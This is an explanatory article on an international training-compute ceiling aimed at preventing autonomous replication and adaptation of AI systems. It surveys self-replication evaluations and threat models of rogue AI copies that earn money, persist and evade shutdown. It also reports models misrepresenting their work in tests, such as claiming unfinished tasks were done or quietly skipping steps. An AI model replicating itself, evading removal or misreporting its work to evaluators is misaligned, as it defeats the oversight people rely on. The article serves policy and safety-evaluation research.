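# Should an international training-compute ceiling be set to block autonomous replication and adaptation?

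## Compute ceilings and AI systems that copy themselves

A compute ceiling is an agreed limit on the amount of arithmetic that anyone may use to train an AI model. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed international ceilings since 2023, usually as draft treaties, but no group of states has adopted one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) was an early proposal, and its main provision was a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed level of computation. The ceiling is meant to stop dangerous systems before they exist, while that is still practical.

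Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is the ability of an AI system to get money and computing power, set up working copies of itself and keep running without human help, even while people try to shut it down. A system that used this ability could keep operating after its developer lost control of it.

The case for setting an international training-compute ceiling low enough that no model ever gains the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously depends heavily on how developers make models and on how little it takes to run a finished one.

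### Training, running and copying a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, divided into words or parts of words called tokens, and predicts the next token. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. These start out more or less random, so the first predictions are useless. Training improves the weights in small steps. In each step, a computer runs a stretch of text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next, works out how a slight change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can write, program and answer questions.

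This long first run on broad data is called pre-training. Post-training then shapes the model for particular work. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Post-training has usually taken far less computation than pre-training.

Running the finished model is called inference. The weights no longer change; a computer loads them, takes in the user's text and generates a reply one token at a time. By itself, a model only produces output. To turn it into an agent, developers add a scaffold, which is software that repeatedly reads the output, carries out any commands in it (such as opening a web page or starting a program) and returns the results to the model as new input.

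Everything a model gains from training is stored in its weights. Anyone with the weights file, suitable chips and the software to run it can start a copy that works exactly as well as the original. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone may download, at about one terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary consumer disk. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI runs, but a few GPUs can run it afterwards.

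Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt the race to more powerful AI. Barnett concludes from this gap that restricting training is much easier than restricting inference or verifying that a dangerous model has been deleted. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves further copies along the way, so a government that deleted a model would struggle to prove to a rival that no copy survived. Restricting inference would mean watching even small clusters.

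Self-copying is a fairly modest feat for an AI agent, since it only requires moving a file and starting a program on another machine. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tests whether a system can produce a separate, running copy of itself without human assistance. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is much more demanding, because the system must also pay for its hardware and keep running despite people's efforts to remove it.

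### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second would then correspond to the car's speed.

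For language models a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from what happens to each weight for each token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much again, hence four more operations. A model with 14.7 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

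6 × (14.7 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The figure 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent multiplies it by ten. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for those models the formula uses the number of active parameters instead of the total.

Inference needs only the prediction step, which takes about two operations per weight per token. The model in the example could generate about 54 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it.

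There is no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas EU law also includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. It also sets a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models. A developer who uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning could therefore stay under a ceiling if only pre-training counted, but far exceed it if everything counted.

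### Why treaty drafters limit compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they settle for limiting training compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

Compute is at least somewhat related to ability. Researchers have found scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the score jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. They may well be right, but all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether an agent's copy of itself runs on another machine.

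If a treaty relied on testing directly for abilities, the tests would come after training, when the weights already exist and may have been copied. Results also shift with small changes in the wording of prompts, and evaluators find it much harder to show that an ability is absent than that it is present.

Compute is easier to predict before a training run and to verify afterwards. Developers have to plan a large run and reserve chips for it, so they know roughly how much compute it will use before it begins. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards, for instance against the chip-hours that cloud companies bill. Inspectors can also count the chips, which are expensive and come from a handful of manufacturers. Scher and colleagues also cite an arms control precedent, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at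 150 kilotons. A numerical limit like this avoids disputes over what a vaguer phrase means.

Compute is still not a measure of danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using thresholds as a filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A ceiling relies more heavily on compute, because it bans a model without the closer look that might have cleared it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a fixed ceiling. To address this, Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body revise the ceiling and would also restrict some AI research, a far more intrusive step than counting chips.

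### The scale of the numbers

The best-known compute threshold in force is the European Union AI Act's, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The Act does not forbid training such a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26.

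Treaty proposals tend to set lower thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, some for triggering oversight and others for capping training. Scher and colleagues propose banning new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a level that 50 to 100 models had already passed by mid-2025.

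The largest training runs already far exceed all of these thresholds. The largest known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times a ceiling of 10^24. Developers now publish few of the relevant details, so the true maximum is probably higher. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs of 2026 would exceed 10^27 FLOP.

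The last column of the table is based on an estimate by Scher and colleagues that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. The other times scale in proportion.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it marks | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Threshold in Miotti's treaty draft | 18 hours |
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins, in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 1 week |
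| 10^24 | Ban on new training, in the same draft | 2 years |
| 1.6 × 10^24 | The worked example above | 3 years |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025 | 6 years |
| 10^25 | EU reporting line | 20 years |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 1,000 years |

Sixteen chips is also the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. A cluster of that size could reach the monitoring threshold in a week, but would need to run without interruption for two years to reach the threshold for the ban.

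### What the existing drafts aim at

The treaty drafts that give numbers justify them by the risk of superintelligence, or of catastrophe in general, rather than by replication. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They chose 10^24 because they expect models below it to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and because it leaves some margin for better algorithms. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the same draft says the thresholds are meant to prevent the training of superintelligence while leaving most household and personal use alone. It covers all fifteen articles and does not mention replication.

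Related papers mention replication, but none uses it to set a compute ceiling. The review by Scholefield and colleagues lists it, as self-proliferation, among dangerous abilities that evaluators might test for. Finke includes autonomous AI entities, along with engineered pandemics and unemployment, among the risks that might lead states to sign. Barnett goes furthest, counting the release of models capable of ARA as one of fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI. But Barnett adds that some of these systems might spread widely and still be far from able to do large-scale harm, and does not propose basing the ceiling on them. No other treaty draft from 2025 or 2026 appears to name replication as its target either.

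Supporters of a ceiling set to block autonomous replication and adaptation therefore have to assemble their proposal from two kinds of source, neither written as a treaty. In "red-line" statements, scientists and public figures list things that no AI system should be able to do. In evaluation work, researchers measure how close existing models come to doing them. Supporters still need a way to translate an ability into a FLOP figure.

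Opinion on the proposal divides four ways. Supporters would set the ceiling below the level needed for autonomous replication and adaptation because they see a self-sustaining population of AI systems as an irreversible loss of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes a description of this as a "point of no return". Critics think replication is the wrong target, since a system that can copy itself may still be too weak to do serious damage. MIRI's researchers want a strict ceiling to prevent superintelligence, and would set it so low that replication would hardly be a separate concern. Others would focus on securing the weights of capable models and monitoring the computing power any copy would need.

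## How evaluators define autonomous replication and adaptation

Evaluators broadly agree on what autonomous replication and adaptation looks like, but they set different thresholds for it. Some count any system that can copy its files to a second machine and start them there. Others also require the system to pay for the machine, and a few require it to keep running while a cloud company or a police force tries to remove it. Drafters who want a ceiling low enough to prevent the ability would have to choose among these thresholds, and their choice could change the ceiling substantially.

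### The 2023 definition

The name comes from ARC Evals, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and now calls itself METR. Writing for the group, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave a single name to a cluster of three abilities: acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and adapting to unfamiliar problems. Their working definition turns the cluster into four requirements. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can, on its own:

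- make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

It has to manage all four. The phrase "to the extent that" makes ARA a matter of degree, which suits researchers tracking progress but would be awkward in a treaty.

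Kinniment and colleagues deliberately did not require a system to steal its own weights or break out of its developer's control to count as capable of ARA. They wanted a measure that would remain valid after a leak or theft, when the system would already have its weights and its new owners might fine-tune it to bring out whatever ability it had. They hoped that measuring ARA would inform decisions about security, monitoring and alignment, and argued that once a system could multiply outside human control, it would become much harder to put an upper limit on the risks it posed.

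The group tested four simple agents on twelve tasks that a replicating system might well have to perform. These included finding recently hired employees of a company, copying a model's weights from one server to another, installing the open-weight model GPT-J, writing a basic scaffold, and tricking a simulated student into giving up a password. The group could not run the password task on real people, so it made the simulation clearly easier than reality, which makes a failure more informative than a success. If a model refused a task, the evaluators overrode the refusal because they were testing the agents' ability rather than their willingness. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

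### Looking for the point of danger

Although an agent that fails at simple tasks is no great threat, succeeding at them does not necessarily make it one. One of the group's researchers, writing in a personal capacity, therefore tried to describe the level of ability at which nobody could still rule out serious danger. The researcher was concerned about a system that took over a share of the cybercrime or outsourcing business, with that share perhaps worth billions of dollars, and either stayed hidden from the police or withstood fairly serious attempts to shut it down.

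No laboratory test can establish that a system would get that far, so the researcher's threshold is easier to reach than the danger itself. Evaluators would imagine the system in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a copy of its own weights and scaffold, and a little money. To meet the threshold, it would have to earn more than it spends, fund and create a few replicas with roughly the same starting resources, and become plausibly resilient to people who want to remove it. Evaluators would assume that a system able to get from one copy to a few could get to many. They would give it favourable conditions wherever a realistic test would be unsafe. It would only have to cope with the modest changes of a normal year, such as a freelancing site closing or a cloud company blocking its browser.

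Resilience is the least certain part of the definition. The researcher would accept either a basic ability to hide its traces or an ability to get computing power in several unrelated ways, but admitted having little confidence that either would be enough in practice. This is reasonable for a warning line because it errs on the side of caution, though a system could cross the line and still be easy to stop.

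The researcher added sample tasks to make the threshold easier to apply. Almost any ARA-capable system should manage the easier ones, such as opening a cloud account or installing GPT-J, but a system could do all of them and still be far from ARA. The harder ones included building a booking website for a client paying about $2,000 and fine-tuning a language model. An ARA-capable system might fail any one of these and work around the failure. A developer could then promise that no agent built on its models would pass more than some share of the harder tasks, such as half. A treaty could adopt this rule more easily than the underlying definition, because inspectors can count passed tasks but cannot observe plausible resilience.

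### Testing the parts

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, which this UK government body published in 2025, is a more systematic attempt to split the ability into parts. The institute adapted fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. The analyst starts from the event to be prevented, works out what has to happen for it to occur, and repeats the exercise for each of those conditions until they are small enough to test. For autonomous replication, the institute arrived at four parts:

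- obtaining weights, which means extracting them from a controlled environment;
- replicating onto compute, or setting itself up on new systems;
- obtaining resources, which covers both money and computing power;
- persistence, or keeping access to its machines and staying out of human control for extended periods.

These four parts contain 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in all. In one family, the agent signs up for a cloud account. In another, it tries to extract model weights protected by security measures of varying strength. A third tests whether it can pass a simple version of the identity checks that banks run on new customers. The recursive replication tasks come closest to testing the whole ability. In these, the agent must set up a copy of itself across a network of machines, and the copy must then be able to do the same. The institute ran all the tasks in sealed-off environments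 and simulated outside services such as payment companies where it could.

If replication needs all four parts, an AI model that cannot manage one of them cannot replicate. A developer can therefore use that failure in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The institute limits the claim to "the model we are considering", meaning its own breakdown of the problem, and says only that such a system "likely" cannot replicate.

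That caution is justified, because some routes bypass a part. An open-weight model does not need to extract its weights, and a human accomplice could pass the bank's identity check. A model might therefore fail at both theft and identity checks and still meet the 2023 definition, which assumes the model already has its weights. For open-weight models, only failures on parts other than these two provide much evidence of safety.

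Success on every part proves less than it might seem to. The institute's headline measure is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model gets above 50% on this measure with a success rate of only about 6.7% per attempt:

1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.5

If a system had this success rate at each of four independent steps and could not retry any of them, it would complete the sequence about once in 50,000 runs. That estimate is too low for steps that an agent can repeat, such as opening an account. It is more realistic for stealing weights, where a failed first attempt may alert the people guarding them. The institute therefore does not claim that a model that passes every component task can replicate.

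*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) estimates overall self-replication ability by combining success rates on sub-tasks, such as finding the agent's files, retrieving weights and copying files between machines. This may be good enough for ranking models, but as an estimate of whether a model could replicate itself, it leaves out the considerable difficulty of joining the steps together. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

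### Testing the whole sequence

An end-to-end test avoids this problem but has a narrower scope. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai gave each system access to a second device and asked it to create a copy there that had the same functionality and would keep working if the original stopped. The system had to log in to the second device, transfer the weights and code, and start the model and the agent software that uses it. The team gave no detailed instructions for these steps and counted a trial as successful when both the model and the agent software on the second device responded to requests.

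The Fudan team calls the first step "resource acquisition", although no money is involved and the agent only logs in to a machine that the researchers have provided. The AI Security Institute uses almost the same words for earning money and obtaining computing power. Readers who compare results by their labels could easily think that the Fudan systems completed a much harder task. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a commentary on an earlier experiment by the same team, similarly notes that the system copied its weights and scaffold and adjusted its strategy after errors, but fell short of METR's threshold for ARA.

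The Fudan team mainly tested open-weight models because the developer of a proprietary model can stop an agent built on it, along with any copies. The agent and its copies all send their requests to the developer's servers, so they stop working when the developer switches the model off.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, made the test harder in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) by requiring the agent to break into the target machine before copying itself there. The test tracks eight milestones, from discovering the target to running a copy that answers requests, and a run succeeds only if it reaches the last one. In a stricter version, the copy must then attack another machine and copy itself there. The targets were deliberately easy, each with one known type of weakness and no defenders, and the experiment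 did not test whether the agent could keep its access after breaking in.

In some of these tests, the model installed a different model rather than a copy of itself. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A success shows that the proprietary model can break into a machine and set up a working agent there, but the new agent runs on Qwen and may be considerably less capable than the one that installed it. A treaty inspector would have to decide whether this counts as replication.

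### What it means to survive

METR has since put much more emphasis on survival. In a 2025 report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assessed a threat it calls rogue replication, in which AI systems can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can evade shutdown. The definition no longer lists installing weights or changing strategy, though a system would presumably need to do both.

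METR did not test any of this directly but relied on the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. It put the horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, projected a rise to 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 on aggressive assumptions, and took 20 hours as a cautious upper bound. It judged that agents at that level would still be too unreliable to keep their resources while fraud investigators and the police were looking for them. The report does not give a horizon at which rogue replication would become possible. The method can therefore provide reassurance while models are well short of the ability, but it does not show at what level of ability a ceiling should stop them.

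*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades copying and persistence separately, each from level 0 to level 5. The copying levels start with duplicating a file and starting a new process, then move to copying to a neighbouring container (a walled-off environment on the same computer), copying to a remote machine, and finally managing copies across many systems. The persistence levels range from a program that stops when its parent program stops to one embedded in the hardware. The benchmark's five tasks reach only level 2 on each scale.

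Raizada and colleagues also combine the results into a score. With their default settings, the score for a task is

R = 100 × g × D × V × S × I × e^(−P)

Here g is 1 for a success and at most one half for partial progress, D rises with the number of generations of copies, and V is higher for faster runs and S for stealthier ones. I averages ratings of reasoning, tool use and recovery from errors, and P is a penalty for using too many resources. The benchmark allows one generation of copies, which caps D at about 0.78. An agent that takes exactly the expected time gets 0.5 for V, so it scores about 39 out of 100 even if its run is otherwise flawless. A model's overall score is the geometric mean across tasks, so one very slow or wasteful task can greatly lower it.

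The score measures efficiency more than ability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and scored 7.58, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and scored 52.76. A treaty that set a limit on this score could have banned Claude 3.5 Sonnet and allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*SOCK* also tests only modest copying. By default, each container has one gigabyte of disk space and about ten megabytes of network traffic, far too little for the weights of a frontier model. The agent copies its program, but the copy would still depend on a model running elsewhere. *SOCK* leaves out buying computing power because it is hard to simulate, although Raizada and colleagues regard it as central to the higher levels of persistence. Persistence in *SOCK* means restarting on a given machine, so a program that is very hard to remove from a computer could still stop when the owner unplugs it.

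Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe survival as a race. They set out four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor pays for everything. An agent reaches the second when its expected revenue covers its running costs, including failed attempts:

E[R] ≥ C

At this stage, a cloud company can still stop it by closing one account, however much money it has. At the third level, the agent sets up new copies faster than its opponents remove them:

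λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

At the fourth, it can also revise its own code and tactics as conditions change, and keep the revisions that work.

To illustrate the second inequality, suppose each copy starts another every ten days on average, and defenders remove each copy after eight days on average. The replication rate is then 0.100 per day and the removal rate is 0.125, so the population shrinks by about 2.5% a day. If defenders take twelve days instead, the population grows by about 1.7% a day, even though the model is no more capable. Because survival depends partly on the people opposing the system, neither a test of the model alone nor a limit on its training compute can settle whether it would survive.

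### Ability and inclination

Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries. In most of the tests described so far, evaluators measure capability by telling the agent what to do, but the agent may refuse. The largest Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested refused in 77 of 124 runs and produced a working copy in 9 of the other 47. They report a success rate of 19%, which is appropriate for measuring capability because it excludes refusals. The success rate across all runs was 7%.

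Open refusals are easy to spot, but the AI Security Institute also saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, refuse once they noticed that the environment was simulated, and quietly skip steps that seemed ethically dubious. Such behaviour makes a model look less able than it is, so an argument that rests on the model's inability could be dangerously wrong.

Propensity tests measure whether a system replicates without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one in which an agent must keep a service running under a changing load while an automated process periodically shuts down parts of it to save resources. The evaluators watch whether the agent starts copying itself in response. In a similar test, the Fudan team gave the system an unrelated task during which it could discover that people intended to shut it down. In another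 experiment, the team told the system to avoid being shut down, which again measures capability.

A compute ceiling calls for a definition of ARA based on capability, because a ceiling limits what models can do and has no particular effect on what they are inclined to do. A model's reluctance to replicate also offers little protection once its weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune it away. At least one AI developer's safety policy defines ARA by capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy's threshold, which applies to a model given access to its own weights and a prompt telling it to replicate. The model crosses the threshold if it can keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to create any number of replicas.

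### The definitions side by side

Usage has become looser and more varied. Zhou and Freeman describe ARA as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control, and do not mention earning money. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a proposal for technical standards, uses the term self-proliferation for a system's ability to copy itself and its components outside its local environment. It counts copying within a single data centre as self-proliferation, and lists earning or stealing money as something self-proliferation can include.

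| Source of the definition | Copying | Earning | Surviving opposition | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* | Yes, even within one data centre | Optional | No | No |
| *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* | Yes, to a device it can already use | No | No | Only to obstacles in the task |
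| Air and colleagues | Yes, after breaking in | No | No | Only to obstacles in the task |
| Raizada and colleagues | Yes, in levels | Out of scope | Only as restarting on a machine | Only as recovery from errors |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The ARC Evals researcher's danger threshold | Yes, a few copies | Yes, at a profit | Plausibly | Yes, to about a year's changes |
| AI Security Institute | Yes, including extracting weights | Money or computing power | Yes | Not a separate part |
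| METR, on rogue replication | Implied | Must acquire resources | Yes | Implied |
| Qu and colleagues, fourth level | Yes | Yes, covering costs | Yes, outpacing removal | Yes, including its own code |

A hypothetical agent, built on an open-weight model, writes product descriptions for online shops and earns slightly more than it spends. It uses the surplus to rent servers, installs its weights and scaffold on them, and improves its own software. When one marketplace bans it, it finds another. But it keeps all its servers on one cloud account, under a name that anyone could trace. The cloud company finds out what the agent is and closes the account, and every copy stops within the hour.

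This agent can replicate by the Fudan team's definition, and it meets all four of Kinniment and colleagues' requirements. It is incapable of rogue replication in METR's sense because it cannot keep its resources. It reaches only the second of the four levels that Qu and colleagues describe, and the AI Security Institute could cite the agent's failure at persistence as evidence that it cannot replicate autonomously.

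If a treaty banned the training of any model "capable of autonomous replication and adaptation" without defining the phrase, one government could call a model a clear violation while another called the same model legal, and each could cite a respectable definition. To prevent this, the treaty would have to specify what the system has at the start, which scaffolds and fine-tuning testers may use, how many attempts the system gets and how testers deal with refusals. It would also have to specify what the system must survive, because "evading shutdown" could mean keeping spare copies with several cloud companies or breaking into secured computing clusters, which is much harder.

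The loosest definitions are the easiest to test, but a ceiling based on them would come too late to prevent anything. The Fudan team found in early 2025 that 11 of the 32 systems it tested could already copy themselves, some of them using models small enough for a personal computer. The strictest definitions are closer to the feared outcome, but nobody can safely test for them in the real world, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were. Drafters would probably do best to test the essential tasks separately, as the AI Security Institute does, and set the ceiling where models still clearly fail at one of them. For open-weight models, that task could not be obtaining the weights, which are already public. Such a ceiling would be lower than necessary, since a model can pass every task and still be unable to combine them.

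## The case for setting the ceiling below autonomous replication

Supporters accept a ceiling lower than it strictly needs to be because they think that one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. If the ceiling turns out too low, states can raise it. If it turns out too high and a self-sustaining AI system gets loose, lowering the ceiling will not bring the system back. Their argument runs as follows:

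1. Nobody can recall an AI system that pays for its own computers, spreads its own copies and adapts to attempts to remove it.
2. Once the public or a thief has the weights of such a model, no later rule reaches every copy.
3. Copies that resist removal outlast the others, so the surviving population becomes harder to control.
4. A limit therefore has to take effect before anyone trains such a model.
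5. Before training, governments can limit compute, but they cannot observe what the model will be able to do.
6. States should therefore agree on a compute ceiling below the level at which a model could gain ARA.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, executive director of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), argued for the first three steps in 2024. Segerie concluded that people working on AI safety should make a nonproliferation treaty one of their main proposals, but did not suggest a FLOP figure. The case for limiting compute comes from treaty drafters such as Miotti and Scher et al., who were mostly concerned about other dangers.

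### Why nobody could recall the copies

Segerie imagines an agent that rents cloud machines for its copies and earns at least enough to cover the rent. The number of such agents would probably level off eventually, but Segerie thinks they would still resemble an endemic virus.

People would have to find every copy of an autonomously replicating AI to get rid of it. Shutting down the internet would stop the spread, but the world's logistics depend on the internet, and Segerie expects cities would eventually starve. Even if every large cloud company restarted its machines, a copy might lie dormant on a private computer, or somebody might download the weights and deliberately start again.

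Complete removal is hard because defenders must find every copy. If they find each copy with probability p, independently of the others, their chance of finding all N is p^N. With p = 0.99, they have a 37% chance of clearing 100 copies, but only about one chance in 23,000 of clearing 1,000.

However, the assumption of independence favours the agent, because copies of one model share the same files and habits, and a method that finds one may well find nearly all. This is why adaptation matters so much to the argument. Segerie calls ARA a point of no return only for systems with full adaptation, which can hide successfully and resist shutdown. Segerie expects early versions to be "very dumb" and thinks people could stop them if they caused enough disruption, though the response to Covid leaves some doubt about how competently people would do it.

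Segerie estimates a 60% chance that a system with full adaptation would lead to an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. This is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and it applies only once such a system exists. If there is a 5% chance that the next generation of models will produce such a system and that it will be let loose, Segerie's estimate implies a 3% risk from that generation. That is a very large risk to take for one round of new products. Segerie does not expect the first such agents to kill everyone, but thinks humans would lose control well before anyone died.

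A ceiling would also forbid useful models along with dangerous ones. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry warns that appeals to precaution tend to ignore the benefits people give up. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But Boudry grants an exception for harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible, as does Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precautionary rules. The case for the ceiling therefore depends on replication being irreversible, because a system that was merely expensive to remove would not justify so broad a ban.

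Segerie worries most about open-weight models, whose files would spread through file-sharing networks, where nobody could delete them. A nonproliferation treaty could let a few trusted developers keep such models as long as they did not release them. A ceiling is stricter because it bars everyone from making them. The argument for the stricter rule is that a developer would have to protect the weights from thieves and disloyal staff for as long as the files existed, and a single failure would be permanent. A ceiling does not depend on perfect security, but it does nothing about weights that are already public.

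### Selection among the copies

Supporters think the copies would become more harmful through natural selection, rather than just remain a permanent nuisance. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that it usually favours selfish ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on that work, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans, so a system can have them without any selfish motive.

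Segerie applies this to agents that have escaped control. Those that avoid deletion will remain, whatever their original purpose, so selection will act on their goals as well as their abilities. An agent might survive by playing dead, as simulated organisms did in one evolution experiment.

Suppose again that each copy starts another every ten days on average, while defenders remove each copy after eight. The population shrinks by about 2.5% a day. Now suppose that 10 copies out of 10,000 have a change that lets them last twelve and a half days, and that they pass it on. Those copies increase by 2% a day while the rest decline. After about five months, there are roughly 215 of each kind, and within another week the total starts to rise. By then the population has fallen by 96%, so the defenders may think they have won.

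The example holds only if copies differ and pass on their differences. A copy of a weights file is normally identical to the original, so variation has to come from agents or people who alter the weights, the scaffold or the stored instructions. Selection therefore requires adaptation as well as replication.

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, argues that AI systems may soon be able to evolve. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, says in its announcement of the paper that AI systems could inherit improvements acquired during use and could improve by design, whereas organisms have to wait for useful mutations. The three researchers want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

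In *The Selfish Machine?*, the main reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich point out that evolution becomes less Darwinian as people direct it more. Developers decide which models to keep and which to discard, much as dog breeders do. Breeders produced docile dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics, so developers may be able to produce docile models without understanding their inner workings. Boudry adds that a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving people, because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception succeeds.

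This is a good reply to the claim that commercial competition will by itself produce power-seeking AI, but it is much weaker against the argument for the ceiling, because humans no longer control the reproduction of a system capable of ARA. Müller and colleagues make the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment selects. Boudry also accepts that selection in the wild could eventually produce a drive for self-preservation, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

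The speed remains in dispute. Boudry thinks that such drives might take millions of rounds of selection. At ten days a round, one million rounds would take about 27,000 years. Deliberate improvements would shorten this, but nobody knows by how much. A single trait, such as resistance to removal, could spread in months, as in the example above. A general tendency to seek power over humans would be a much bigger change, and Boudry notes that parasites almost never kill off their host populations. The selection argument therefore gives good reason to expect clean-up to get harder with time, but much less reason to expect a takeover.

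### Red lines on replication

Scientists and governments have already named replication as something to prevent, though few have connected it to compute. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opposes any AI system that could copy or improve itself unless people had expressly agreed to this and taken part in it. The same limit applies to a system that builds new ones at least as capable as itself.

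The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the officials were enthusiastic.

CeSIA and The Future Society, a group that works on AI governance, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They urge governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026.

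The call, published in French on the campaign's website as *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, does not mention self-replication. The website gives a ban on developing systems that can replicate without human authorisation as one of several examples of red lines, but states that the campaign endorses no specific one. It would therefore be wrong to count all the signatories as supporters of a ban on replication, let alone of a compute ceiling.

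Governments came closest to such a red line at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In a ministerial statement, 27 countries and the European Union listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval among the abilities that could pose severe risks (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The United States signed, but China did not. The ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The UK government presented this as the first agreement to develop shared thresholds (*New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*).

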